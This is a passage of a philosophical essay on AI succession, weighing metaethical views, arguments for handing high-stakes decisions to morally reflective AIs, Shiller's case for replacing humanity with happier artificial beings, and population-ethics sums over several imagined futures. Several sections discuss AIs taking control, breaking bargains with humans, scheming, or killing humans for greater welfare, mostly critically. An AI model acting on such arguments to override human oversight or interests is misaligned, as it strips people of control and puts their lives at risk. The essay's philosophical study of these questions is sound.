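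Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of beings who value things. Someone's own values, together with the facts, determine what she has reason to do. This leaves no coincidence to explain, because nobody's values have to match anything outside them. The human and the successor could both be right by their own values, though either could still have misunderstood what those values imply. Human values are the standard for humans simply because humans have them. Street accepts the uncomfortable consequence that a perfectly coherent being who valued only torture would be making no mistake.

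Realists have replied that selection explains some moral beliefs better than others. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, in "The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason" (2012), point out that an animal that treated strangers' good as equal to its own would leave fewer descendants. Selection therefore can't easily explain why anyone believes Sidgwick's axiom, and they suggest that people discovered it by reasoning, as they did higher mathematics, which no ancestor needed. If this is right, evolution undermines the preference for one's own kind but not the impartial standard, which would weaken the position of the human who prefers A.

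This reply is incomplete, because Sidgwick's axiom concerns whose good counts and leaves open what is good. As Guy Kahane noted in "Evolution and Impartiality" (2014), the belief that pain is bad has an obvious evolutionary explanation, so someone who rejects every belief that evolution can explain will have an impartial principle and nothing to apply it to. The attack on partiality also works only if there is a truth about value that partial people could get wrong. If Street is right that value depends on attitudes, then explaining a mother's love by evolution gives no reason to distrust it.

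The dilemma also applies to machines. Developers train AI systems on human writing and then adjust them towards answers that people rate highly. A realist must explain how this process relates to moral truth. If it does so only through the judgement of human raters, a machine starts with the same doubtful values as humans. It could improve on them only by reasoning, so anyone who expects AI to discover moral truth relies on the kind of reply de Lazari-Radek and Singer gave.

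### Yudkowsky's pebble-sorters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, also defended the authority of human values, but through an account of what moral words mean. In "Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps" (2008), he imagined a species that is passionate about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. They approve of heaps of 7 or 23 and scatter heaps of 8. A war they fought over heaps of 1,957 pebbles ended when a philosopher displayed heaps of 19 and 103, whose sizes multiply to 1,957. The reader sees that a heap is correct when its number of pebbles is prime, but the pebble-sorters have no theory of what makes a heap correct.

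Humans can agree with the pebble-sorters about which numbers are prime without caring about the answer. In "Moral Error and Moral Disagreement", from the same year, Yudkowsky argued that goodness works similarly. "Good" refers to the many things humans care about, such as happiness, freedom, fairness and friendship, and to what these would imply if people thought them through. He also thinks these values are fragile, meaning that a future without one of them might be nearly worthless. On his view, a machine designed only to make paperclips has no false beliefs about what is good. It could correctly work out which actions are good and still make paperclips, because its choices don't depend on goodness.

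On this theory, a successor that prefers Future B because it contains more of some alien quantity isn't disagreeing with the human about goodness. If the things humans care about favour A after reflection, then A is simply better, and it would remain better even if humans changed. A pill that made everybody enjoy murder would not make murder good, because "good", as people use the word now, refers to what they care about now. Blackburn reached a similar conclusion about kicking dogs, but he would let the human call the successor mistaken, whereas Yudkowsky thinks there is no shared question that either could be mistaken about.

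This last point is hard to believe. R. M. Hare, in *The Language of Morals* (1952), imagined a missionary who lands among cannibals and learns that they use a word like "good" to praise people who collect scalps, while he uses "good" to praise people who don't. If each word referred to whatever its users praise, the missionary and the cannibals could both be speaking truly and would have no quarrel. But they plainly have one, since each side is telling people how to live. Yudkowsky can reply that their plans conflict even though their beliefs don't, as when two drivers want the same parking space. People who think that a moral argument with a successor would be more than a conflict of plans will want a different theory.

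The theory also works only if humans share a standard. If Musk's and Page's deepest concerns differ, "good" might refer to different things when each of them uses it. Yudkowsky expected most human disagreements to shrink with knowledge and reflection, because human brains have a common design, but nobody has tested this. Even if he is right, what humans care about after reflection could favour B.

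### Would more intelligent minds be morally better?

In Yudkowsky's story, some pebble-sorters are confident that any sufficiently intelligent machine would build only correct heaps, which are those with a prime number of pebbles. Readers can see that such a machine might have no interest in heaps. Humans who expect superintelligence to be kind may be making the same mistake, unless morality, unlike prime heaps, motivates every intelligent mind.

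The argument that greater intelligence leads to moral behavior needs four premises. Moral truths must exist, reasoning must be able to discover them, and greater intelligence must make their discovery more likely. A mind that discovers what it ought to do must also be moved to do it. This last premise is probably the weakest, because a student can write the best essay in the class on our duties to the poor, believe all of it, and still give them nothing.

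History provides examples both for and against the idea that greater intelligence brings better values. In the eighteenth century Jeremy Bentham, who was brilliant, wrote in defence of homosexuality when English law punished it with death. Eight of the fifteen men who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews held doctorates. But these cases are little evidence of what a superintelligence would do, because humans differ little in intelligence compared with the gap that might separate them from a superintelligence.

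*The Superwisdom Thesis*, a forum essay, bypasses the problem of motivation by treating the recognition of value as part of intelligence. It starts from problems that different minds would solve in the same way. For example, any engineer on any planet could discover that hexagons, as in a honeycomb, divide a surface into equal cells with the least total wall. The essay concludes that a superintelligence would recognise objective value everywhere, including in humans, and would preserve humans. But the geometry only shows how to save wax if one wants to store honey. Different minds could accept it and still disagree about what to do with the honey.

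In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the opposing view, the *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and a system can be very skilled in this sense and use that skill to make paperclips. The thesis is compatible with moral realism, because a machine might never form moral beliefs, or might form true ones and be indifferent to them. But Bostrom's claim is only about which minds are possible. It doesn't show that the minds people build will be indifferent to morality, since they will have learned from human writing and human approval.

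One can reject convergence on morality and still expect machines to have interesting goals. In *AI Superseding Humanity is a GOOD Thing?!*, Shapira debated an accelerationist known as Lumpenspace, who denied that intelligence tends towards morality but was sure that a superintelligence would not fill the universe with paperclips, because that would be boring. But boredom is a trait of animals that benefit from exploring, and a mind without it would have no reason to find the millionth paperclip duller than the first. Lumpenspace also insisted that nobody can predict how a superintelligence would think, which is hard to reconcile with being sure of what it would find boring.

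The British philosopher Nick Land goes further and rejects orthogonality. In "Against Orthogonality" (2013), he starts from the common observation that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources, protect itself and become more intelligent. Most writers treat these as means to some further end, but Land argues that nature has never produced any other kind of end. Hunger and lust, for instance, began as means to survival and reproduction, but animals came to want food and sex for their own sake. He expects a mind devoted to improving itself to outcompete any mind that improves itself for another purpose, so that intelligence becomes its own end.

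Land's claim is doubtful as a prediction, because a machine whose goal is to make paperclips also has good reason to improve itself first and make the paperclips later. As a standard, it has the same problem as Page's forecast that the best would win, since winning a competition shows only who survives it. Land might answer that there is no higher standard. In that case, his claim describes what the surviving minds will pursue but gives humans no reason to help them.

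Dan Hendrycks, a co-founder of the Center for AI Safety, has pointed out that humans might not be safe even if convergence happens and a superintelligence discovers the moral truth and acts on it. If the truth is that everyone ought to create as much welfare as possible, a perfectly moral machine might kill all humans to make room for happier minds, as in Future C. People who find the idea of a moral superintelligence reassuring usually assume that its morality would resemble theirs, but a realist has to allow that it might differ from theirs and still be correct.

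### The case for morally reflective AIs

The most detailed recent argument for trusting machines with moral questions is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* by Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. He wants AIs to make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous and intelligent than humans, and could react quickly enough during very fast technological change. He also wants these AIs to change their values in response to moral arguments, even when the results surprise people.

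His instructions to the machines would depend on metaethics. If there are objective moral truths, the AIs should find and follow them. If there are none, they should act on a compromise among the views that humans would hold after reflection. He imagines a parliament in which, for instance, 50 per cent of the seats belong to people who want to maximise total welfare, 30 per cent to people who see no moral reason to create extra happy lives, and 20 per cent to people who welcome an extra life only if it is good enough. Anthropic takes a similar approach in the document that guides the character of its AI model, Claude, and its first choice of final standard is not human values. According to the passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes, the company hopes that Claude will follow a "true, universal ethics" if one exists, failing that, any consensus that would grow out of humanity's moral traditions,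 and failing that, the document's own ideals.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks a great deal depends on this. He guesses that the compromise world would have less than a tenth of the value of a world that got morality exactly right, and that a world without moral guidance would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. An ordinary human future would therefore achieve less than 1 per cent of what was possible. These estimates, which he admits are guesses, also depend on value growing roughly in proportion to the resources devoted to it. Someone who thinks that a few thousand years of free and happy human life would already contain much of what makes a future good will see less urgency in how the remaining galaxies are used.

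His evidence that humans would get things wrong is better. Nearly every past society practised some form of oppression that now looks monstrous, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. Most people have never thought about the suffering of wild animals, and they may be just as careless about digital minds, which could vastly outnumber them. He argues that asking AIs for advice wouldn't be enough, because people ignore moral advice they dislike. He compares a human veto over wise machines to a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But the result of a chess game can show whether Carlsen was right to overrule a beginner, and no such result would show that a machine had been right about wild animals.

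Bentham's Bulldog sets conditions that should be met before the handover. People should have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, professional philosophers should have judged the AIs' philosophical ability, and the AIs should have done well at smaller tasks, such as running a company. He would also like the handover to be reversible at first. These conditions would rule out many bad AIs, but they leave a problem, which Street's argument makes more serious. Philosophers who approve of an AI's moral reasoning because it agrees with their own are testing whether it shares their values, and if it disagrees with them, they need some other way to tell insight from error. Once people have assured themselves of the AI's ability, Bentham's Bulldog would ask it whether its conclusions are objectively true, but he leaves the question of how people could get that assurance to later essays.

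### Locking values in or letting them drift

Many people would object that reflective AIs might end up with values that no human alive today would recognise. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the values governing the far future will either stay roughly as they are now or change. Keeping them fixed would be like letting the ancient Egyptians impose their values on everyone who came after them. If they change, the future will look alien whoever is in charge, and without guidance the values that spread will be the ones best at spreading. Careful reflection would at least push them in a better direction.

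This argument works against anyone who wants the year 3000 to share the values of 2026, but it is weaker against people who care about how values change. Most parents accept that their grandchildren will disagree with them, but would still object if somebody rewrote the grandchildren's minds overnight. Human values have changed through arguments, migrations and revolts, and the people who lived with the results took part in them. Someone might welcome another thousand years of such change and still refuse to let machines do the reflecting.

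People could also fix some values and leave others open. Bentham's Bulldog anticipates this objection and says that it amounts to his own compromise, in which something like current human values govern nearby space and reflective AIs decide about the rest. But his compromise divides the universe by place, and one could instead divide values by content, for example by forbidding the killing of unwilling people everywhere and letting everything else change. Some constitutions already protect a few rights from amendment, and few people would compare them to the pharaohs. His proposal also holds some things fixed, since the AIs must keep caring about moral truth and keep some idea of what counts as good reflection, while everything else about their values changes.

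### Caring about the good, whatever it is

A different worry is that the AIs might discover what is truly good and humans might not want it. Philosophers distinguish between caring about the good *de re* and *de dicto*. An environmentalist who loves forests, and would still love them if a philosopher proved they had no value, cares *de re* about something that may be good. Someone who wants to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be, cares about it *de dicto*. The environmentalist has no obvious reason to welcome machines that pursue the good *de dicto*, because they might discover that forests don't matter.

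One of the reasons Bentham's Bulldog gives her is that people ought to want what they would want if they knew more. A man about to drink from a glass has reason to stop if the liquid is poison, even if he doesn't know it. If there are objective values, the environmentalist's wiser self would care about them, so she should too. But the man already wants to live, and learning about the poison only helps him do so, while the environmentalist would have to give up what she wants. She can ask why she should defer to her wiser self if that self no longer loves forests. The answer that true values are by definition worth caring about will satisfy only people who already accept realism.

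He also thinks few people have this problem, since most people who believe in moral truth want to follow it whatever it is. But later in the same essay, he explains why humans would ignore good advice by saying that people have little abstract moral motivation and care mainly about the particular causes that move them, which would make the environmentalist's problem common.

Michael Smith thinks she is also the better person. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends and children. He said that someone has a fetish if their only basic moral concern is to do what is right, and they care about their children because this turns out to be right. Smith was following Bernard Williams, who said that a man who saves his drowning wife both because she is his wife and because morality permits it has had "one thought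 too many".

A machine built to pursue the good, whatever it is, would be Smith's fetishist on a vast scale. It would protect humans only as long as its theory required it. If a subtle error led it to believe that human lives were worth nothing, no affection for anyone would hold it back. A machine that simply cared about people might notice that its theory had gone wrong, as a decent person does when a clever argument ends up justifying murder.

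But the desire to do right as such is useful when direct concern fails. "Smith on Moral Fetishism" (1997), by Hallvard Lillehammer, describes people whose wish to do the right thing keeps them acting well when their affections have faded or led them astray. The same desire explains why someone who is unsure whether fish feel pain would try to find out. A slave owner who cared deeply about his own family and friends, but had no further wish to be good, would have had little reason to question slavery. Smith's objection therefore doesn't defeat the case for reflective AIs, but it counts against the kind that Bentham's Bulldog describes. An AI that cared directly about humans, animals and any digital minds, and also wanted to know if it was mistaken, would be safer than one that only wanted to know what was good.

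Bentham's Bulldog says in a note that if moral facts are just facts about how people use moral language, the AIs should proceed as if there were no moral truths to discover. Yudkowsky's theory seems to fit this description. If it is correct, the AIs would have to follow the compromise among human values without searching for anything beyond them.

### Dividing the cosmos

Bentham's Bulldog proposes that humans keep the solar system and a generous share of resources, while reflective AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. The proposal is meant to reassure people who would dislike the AIs' conclusions. He argues that common-sense morality is mostly about what happens on and around the Earth, whereas nearly all the value that anyone could create lies elsewhere. The Milky Way alone has at least 100 billion stars, so the AIs would be giving up very little.

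The proposal would combine Future A with something like Future B. Someone who adds up welfare would prefer it to either future alone, and someone loyal to humanity would keep what they most wanted to protect. This is an advance because many arguments about succession assume that one side must lose.

But people also care about what happens to distant strangers. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that many humans would be horrified if the AIs filled the galaxies with huge numbers of barely happy lives. The AIs might likewise object if humans kept factory farms or mistreated digital minds in the solar system, and a border would be a poor reason for a morally serious AI to ignore such harm. He accepts this harm in exchange for good values almost everywhere else.

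It is also unclear why the AIs would keep the bargain. They would be following the best moral theory they could find, and they might come to believe that the Sun's energy could support far more happiness if they used it themselves. To rule this out, somebody would have to make the promise to humans permanent, which would lock in a value regardless of what the AIs later concluded. The human share would depend on that exception to the policy of open-ended reflection, unless such promises morally bind even those who could do more good by breaking them.

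### The dispute over handover

In late 2026, people began to quarrel publicly over whether AI should govern humans. Teslo complained that even optimistic visions of the future left little room for human self-determination. She quoted an employee of a large AI laboratory who said that rule by AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and that it was better than everybody dying. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture giving its author's views rather than the company's, described how competition could bring this about without anyone choosing it. If human managers only slow a company down, its owners have a reason to remove them, and if this happens throughout the economy, humans lose their primacy. An outcome isn't good just because people may be unable to avoid it, and both writers plainly regard this one as a loss.

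Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, condemned successionism but defended a version of handover. He defined successionism more narrowly than most writers do, as the view that AIs should take over and kill humans or override their interests. He used "handoverism" for the view that humans should put their own interests first and that aligned AIs in control might serve those interests well. Alexander keeps human interests as the standard and changes only who makes the decisions. Bentham's Bulldog would also change the standard if the AIs discovered a better one.

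Alexander's main moral claim is that a state exists to help individuals achieve their goals. It provides services such as public order and redistribution, and if robots could collect rubbish better than people, nobody would insist on human rubbish collectors. He sees the wish for a human ruler as a kind of nationalism, in which people want a leader from their own group so they can feel on top. White Americans who voted for Barack Obama evidently wanted competence and good character more than a president who looked like them. Alexander asks why voters should reject an AI candidate for being made of silicon if it had more of those qualities than any human candidate and shared their views more closely.

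The comparison with rubbish collection fits some of his proposals better than others. A town can dismiss a bad contractor, and voters could presumably remove an AI president at the next election. But Alexander also suggests giving armies of AI soldiers a built-in loyalty to democracy, so that no human could use them for a coup. He acknowledges that this would be more final than relying on human soldiers. If people could never withdraw it, they would lack the power that customers have to dismiss a contractor.

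Alexander's opponents think that governing oneself has a value that good service can't replace. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, even if it isn't the best in itself. An adult who let a wise guardian make all her decisions might be healthier and richer, but most people would think she had lost something. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a related point when he rejected government by AI. He said that defenders of autocracy have always promised better decisions, and that nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. Alexander could answer that very few people govern anything today, and that one voter among a hundred million has almost no control to lose. That is a fair reply about individuals, but it doesn't address what people might lose together.

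Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, responds to Alexander, who by Zhou's account would tell a superintelligence of godlike wisdom and benevolence to arrange the universe as it saw fit. Zhou refuses to consent to this. He thinks every person and every group is a coalition of conflicting wills, so no authority could satisfy them all, and a permanent peace would create permanent losers who would be right to resist. He concludes that "there is no view from nowhere about humanity" and that humans are correct to put people first, as parents put their children first.

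Zhou's argument about losers is strong, and it applies to a human world government as much as to an AI. It is also a problem for any plan to have machines work out what humanity as a whole would want after reflection, since there may be no single answer. His remark about the view from nowhere is not enough to support his conclusion. Sidgwick could agree that everyone who speaks about humanity does so from a particular point of view, and still think that some of what they say is true from every point of view. Successors could also put their own kind first on the same grounds as Zhou, who gives them no reason to return power except that humans asked.

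In *AI #197* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also opposes handing the future to AI, but he grants that there would be very strong pressure to do so and that once superintelligence exists, every known alternative looks even worse. He and Alexander therefore disagree less about what would happen after superintelligence than about how to judge it. Alexander thinks rule by aligned AIs could be a good outcome, while Mowshowitz takes the lack of any better plan as a reason not to build superintelligence at all, especially since nobody has shown how to align one.

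Neither position removes the conflict between human control and machine rights. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if digital minds have interests that matter, liberal principles would entitle them to vote, and they would then gain power through their numbers, without a coup. On that view, opponents of a handover would have to disenfranchise most of the population to prevent it. A paper from the Center for AI Safety proposed avoiding the problem through "neutralization", or designing AIs so that nobody has grounds to claim rights for them. Mowshowitz called this a terrible mistake that would make the machines less capable and harder to align. He thinks people who don't want powerful beings with a claim to rights should consider not creating them.

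## Sums of welfare: the case for making way for better-off successors

In his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller argued that if people could create artificial beings whose lives went much better than human lives, they should let humanity die out and leave the planet's resources to those beings. This is nearly the opposite of what Mowshowitz recommends. Future B, in which humans dwindle by choice and happier successors follow, comes closest to Shiller's proposal.

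### Shiller's argument

Shiller starts by assuming that people will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love, creativity and whatever free will humans have. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy for designers to leave out the faults of human nature. Evolution selected for traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone happy, so humans age, want things they can't have, and treat each other cruelly because of differences that don't matter.

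He then needs a moral principle, which he calls the *Future Beneficence Principle*. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those future beings are. He supports it with the *Future Nonmaleficence Principle*, which most people already accept. It holds that people should not make themselves better off if future generations would lose far more as a result, even if this changes who will exist.

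The clause about who will exist is there because of what Derek Parfit called the *non-identity problem*. If a country burns coal for another century, that affects who meets whom and when they conceive children, so after a few generations the population consists of different people than if the country had stopped. Those who suffer in the hotter world would never have existed in the cooler one. If their lives are worth living, burning the coal hasn't made any of them worse off, but most people still think it was wrong.

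Shiller derives the *Artificial Replacement Thesis* from all this: once people can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than human lives and use resources more efficiently, they should bring about the extinction of humanity and devote the resources to those creatures. He compares this with Julian Savulescu's view that parents should choose whichever of their possible children has the best expected life. If an artificial child would have the best life, Shiller sees no reason to care that it is made of silicon.

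Under Shiller's proposal, each generation would be smaller than the one before, without force or suicide, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether anyone has an obligation to do this, and he allows that a right to reproduce may entitle people to go on having human children. He claims only that replacement is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". His argument therefore does not support Future C, in which the successors kill everyone.

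### Imperfect lives, improved humans and variety

Some people think hardship helps make a life good, because an achievement that came easily would be worth less. Shiller agrees that obstacles can improve a life, but he thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have just the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to be careless with money so that they will enjoy being solvent more later. If it is good for someone to die eventually, or to fail in love a few times, designers could arrange for that too.

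Others would rather cure humans of their flaws than replace them. Shiller replies that human bodies did not evolve to be easy to fix, and that genes and upbringing interact in ways that may make cruelty or despair impossible to remove without causing other damage. This is a guess about technology and could be wrong. His stronger reply is that even perfected humans would need food and living space, and the same land and energy might support many more machines.

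One might also want to keep humans for the sake of variety, as people want to keep gorillas and blue whales. Shiller answers that designed beings could differ from one another far more than humans do. He adds that humans have done enormous damage to natural variety, and that a less greedy population could let some of it recover. He doesn't seem to care much about natural variety himself. In a footnote he suggests that replacing all animal life on Earth with artificial creatures would be about as plausible as replacing humans, since wild lives contain so much suffering.

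He also suggests keeping a token number of humans in small communities. If those communities last, humanity isn't extinct, and the question becomes how large a share of the world's resources it should have.

Shiller admits that sceptics may take his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his premises. They could deny that anyone will ever create an artificial mind or know that they had done so, find some human value that nothing could replace, or hold that people owe very little to future generations. He considers the first response reasonable but precarious, because better knowledge of minds could undermine it. Doubt about consciousness would also have to be strong to bring B's expected welfare below A's. Even with a one in ten chance that the successors in B feel anything, B's expected total is 800 billion units, against 500 billion in A.

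### From sparing future generations to benefiting them

Shiller thinks it is difficult to justify accepting that we must not ruin the climate for our descendants while denying that we must give up human descendants for the sake of happier machines. One possible justification is that doing harm is worse than failing to help, but he considers that distinction highly suspect. Another is that it is wrong to lower people's well-being but permissible not to raise it. This runs into the non-identity problem: our choice determines which group comes into existence, so no particular future person's well-being goes up or down. Forbidding people to lower future well-being can then only mean forbidding them to choose the worse-off group, and he sees no difference between that and requiring them to choose the better-off one.

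He adds that nearly every large policy does both harm and good in the distant future. If only the harm counted, people would have to reject policies that were beneficial overall.

Shiller doesn't discuss one way to draw the line. Perhaps ruining the climate is wrong because it leaves people without enough of what they need, such as clean water or safety from famine. Someone who believes this can require each generation to leave the next one enough, and can let benefits offset harms when judging whether it has done so, without accepting any duty to turn a good life of 50 into a better one of 80. Shiller's principle would then hold for future people at risk of bad lives, but not for those who would do well in any case.

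His analogy also has a gap concerning the number of people who will exist. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, distinguishes choices that leave this number fixed from choices that change it. Parfit thought that the reason to create someone who will live to 80, rather than someone else who will live only to 60, is as strong as the reason to save a 60-year-old who will then live to 80. Many people find this plausible. But suppose we must choose between saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, and creating a new person who will live to 60. Each option provides sixty years of good life, yet it is hard to believe that the reasons are equally strong. As McMahan notes, Parfit never claimed that they were. People's beliefs about choices that leave the number fixed therefore don't settle what to think about choices that change it.

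A and B contain different numbers of individuals, so Shiller's comparison with ordinary duties to the future doesn't straightforwardly favour B. The comparison works much better for a smaller version of B, in which 10 billion successors with welfare 80 exist instead of 10 billion humans with welfare 50. Anyone who thinks parents should prefer the child with the better life has to explain why the same reasoning fails here. They could appeal to a special tie between humans, but their objection would then no longer be about welfare.

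The principle also applies only if people now alive would lose comparatively little. Shiller expects their loss to be comparatively small, but someone who has always wanted children and grandchildren may think he is asking her to give up the most important thing in her life. She can refuse without violating his principle, because her loss would not be small.

### The sums for A, B and E

Shiller doesn't commit himself to a theory of what makes one population better than another. Philosophers have proposed several, and in Future E, with its enormous number of barely good lives, they come apart. Write u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub> and so on up to u<sub>n</sub> for the welfare of each of the n beings in a future. Three common theories then give its value as follows:

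- Total view: u<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub> + … + u<sub>n</sub>
- Average view: (u<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub> + … + u<sub>n</sub>) / n
- Critical-level view: (u<sub>1</sub> − c) + (u<sub>2</sub> − c) + … + (u<sub>n</sub> − c)

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, explains that the critical level, c, is the welfare at which adding one more life makes the world neither better nor worse. If c is zero, the critical-level view is the same as the total view. If c is above zero, adding a life can make the world worse even if that life is worth living for the person who has it. The table uses c = 10.

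| Future | Number of lives | Welfare of each | Total | Average | Sum above a critical level of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: humans continue | 10 billion | 50 | 500 billion | 50 | 400 billion |
| B: happy successors | 100 billion | 80 | 8,000 billion | 80 | 7,000 billion |
| E: barely happy successors | 1,000 billion | 5 | 5,000 billion | 5 | −5,000 billion |

B ranks first on all three views. Raising the critical level c puts A ahead only when c is above 83, and by then every life in either future counts as a loss. Someone who prefers A to B therefore has to deny either that the value of a future depends only on the welfare in it or that good lives make a future better.

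The views disagree about E. On the total view, E is ten times as good as A, although each life in it is only just worth living. E would also be better than B if it contained more than 1,600 billion such lives. Parfit called this kind of result the *repugnant conclusion*, and he imagined such lives as having no suffering but nothing better than muzak and potatoes. Anyone who argues for successors by adding up welfare has to consider whether she would also make way for successors like these.

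The average view puts E last, but it also implies, oddly, that a single successor with welfare 81, alone in the universe, would be better than the whole of B. The critical-level view avoids that and still ranks E below A if c is higher than about 4.5. But it also implies that a world of 10 billion people in misery, each with welfare −50, is better than E, since that world's sum is −600 billion, which is higher than E's. That is very hard to accept, because everyone in E has a life worth living and nobody in the other world does.

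Some supporters of a critical level would also vary it between species. They value long, unified lives, so they set a lower level for creatures with little sense of their own past and future, and zero for creatures that live only in the present. As Mogensen points out, the repugnant conclusion then returns, with a huge population of ants in place of the barely happy people. Similarly, if E's successors had no sense of themselves over time, their critical level would be zero, their sum would be plus 5,000 billion, and E would rank above A after all. It would be strange if taking away the successors' memories made their future more worth dying out for.

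Mogensen also describes a version of the total view that avoids the repugnant conclusion by giving each life two scores, one for higher goods, such as friendship or scientific understanding, and one for simple pleasures. To compare two populations, one adds up each score separately and uses the total for pleasures only to break a tie in higher goods. If the humans in A have some higher goods and the successors in E have only pleasure, A is better than E however many successors there are. B could still be better than A, since its happy successors could also make friends and do physics, and Shiller expects them to be better at both.

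Counting other animals could change the results again, because humans and successors would affect them differently. Mogensen cites estimates that the number of land vertebrates has fallen by 28 per cent in forty years. On the total view, this decline is a loss if wild animals have lives worth living, and a gain if most of them don't. On a critical-level view, it may be a gain even if their lives are slightly good.

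### Counting only those who exist in any case

All three formulas include people whose existence depends on the choice. The strictest *person-affecting* view counts an effect as good or bad only if it is good or bad for someone who will exist whatever anyone chooses. When humans choose between A and B, those people are roughly the ones alive at the time. The 100 billion successors never exist in A, so on this view their happiness is no reason to prefer B.

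The view gives no reason to prefer A for the sake of future humans either, because they exist only if A is chosen. So the choice depends only on how each future affects the people already here. It counts in favour of A if most of them would like to have grandchildren, and in favour of B if they would enjoy growing old in a rich and peaceful world full of helpful machines.

McMahan thinks a view this strict is unacceptable because it also ignores terrible lives. Suppose the successors in B would suffer horribly, with welfare −80 each. They too would exist only if people created them, so on the strict view their suffering would give nobody a reason not to create them. Many philosophers therefore hold a modified view, the *procreation asymmetry*, on which adding a bad life makes the world worse but adding a good life makes it neither better nor worse.

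This intuitive view has a surprising consequence. In an example Mogensen takes from an argument by John Broome, Afryea exists alone with welfare 5. Adding Beom-seok with welfare 1 doesn't make things worse, since his life is worth living. If they then had 4 each, that would be better than 5 and 1, because welfare would be more equal and the total would be higher. So the world with 4 each can't be worse than the world where Afryea had 5 and was alone. But Afryea has lost 1 unit of welfare, and the only other change was adding Beom-seok, which was supposed to be neutral.

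Broome concludes that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because it can cancel real losses. It can also cancel real gains. If making way for successors harmed living humans, adding happy successors could stop the result from being worse. It could also stop the result from being better if living humans benefited. People who accept the asymmetry may therefore have to say that B is neither better nor worse than A, even if they know exactly how much everyone in B enjoys life.

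Neither view gives humans lasting protection, because what each implies depends on when the choice is made. Once a billion conscious machines exist, they are among those who will exist whatever anyone chooses next, so their interests count on a person-affecting view. If they needed electricity that humans were using to heat swimming pools, humans would have a reason to give them some of it. Anyone who uses this view to reject Shiller's proposal therefore has reason to share Mowshowitz's caution about creating such machines at all.

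### Three views of extinction

Torres uses the distinction between Going Extinct and Being Extinct to sort philosophers into three groups. Nearly all of them agree that human extinction is bad if it involves suffering or cuts lives short. If a disaster kills more and more people over a week, things get worse with every death, but the groups disagree about what happens when the last person dies. On *equivalence* views, the badness stops growing, because it consisted entirely of what happened to the victims. On *further-loss* views, it suddenly increases, because something more than the victims' lives has been lost. On *pro-extinctionist* views, it starts to fall, because it is better if humans no longer exist.

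Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications. On such a view, there is nothing bad about B, provided that the dwindling causes no distress, while C is a catastrophe because of what the successors do to their victims. The case is more awkward if the successors in C kill everybody instantly, without pain or warning. Followers of Epicurus, who believed that death can't harm the person who dies, would struggle to say who was harmed. Most other people will say that the dead have lost the rest of their lives, which is a serious harm even if they never felt it.

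Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches similar conclusions through T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*, which holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Any objection to a principle must appeal to its effects on someone. Finneron-Burns considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause pain or early death, and traumatise people who knew it was coming. She accepts only the last two, because only they involve harm to people who exist. On this account, C is wrong, but B is not wrong if nobody suffers in the process.

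Critics have replied that contractualism doesn't have to exclude people who might never exist, and that these people could also complain about missing a good life. This reply is meant to strengthen the case against extinction, but it would also let possible successors complain. If someone can lose anything by not existing, a successor who would have had welfare 80 has lost more than a human who would have had 50, so the machines may have the stronger complaint.

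Further-loss views are sometimes more hostile to B, but they can also favor allowing it. Sidgwick thought that if everyone refused to have children, it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view, because so much happiness would never exist. In B, successors more than replace that happiness, so his reasoning favors allowing extinction. Other writers in this group fear the loss of art, science or moral responsibility, all of which successors might preserve. Some define humanity broadly enough to include its successors. Bostrom has defined it as intelligent life that originated on Earth, so on his definition humanity doesn't go extinct even in C, where billions of people are murdered.

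To condemn B, a further-loss theorist has to believe that humans have value as such, apart from how well they live or what they achieve. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against adding such a value because, he thinks, it will sometimes conflict with the welfare of future lives and nobody has a plausible way to settle the conflict. In the worked futures, the existence of humanity would have to be worth 7,500 billion units, fifteen times the welfare of all the humans in A, for A to equal B on the total view. Someone could insist that it is worth that much, or that no sum could match it, and loyalty to humanity might well support her. But she would have to prefer A to B however miserable the humans became and however happy the successors were, or name a point at which she would change her mind. Fanciullo's own view is that the reasons to prevent extinction come only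 from the welfare of future lives. On that view, successors are as good a reason as humans, unless it matters whose lives they are.

Adding up welfare can even favour extinction without any successors. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, argues that on most plausible theories that judge acts by their outcomes, large enough gains for the present generation could make up for the loss of all later ones. A generation might then be justified in using up the planet if it benefited enough. Many will find this appalling, which gives them a reason to distrust both the method and its conclusion about B.

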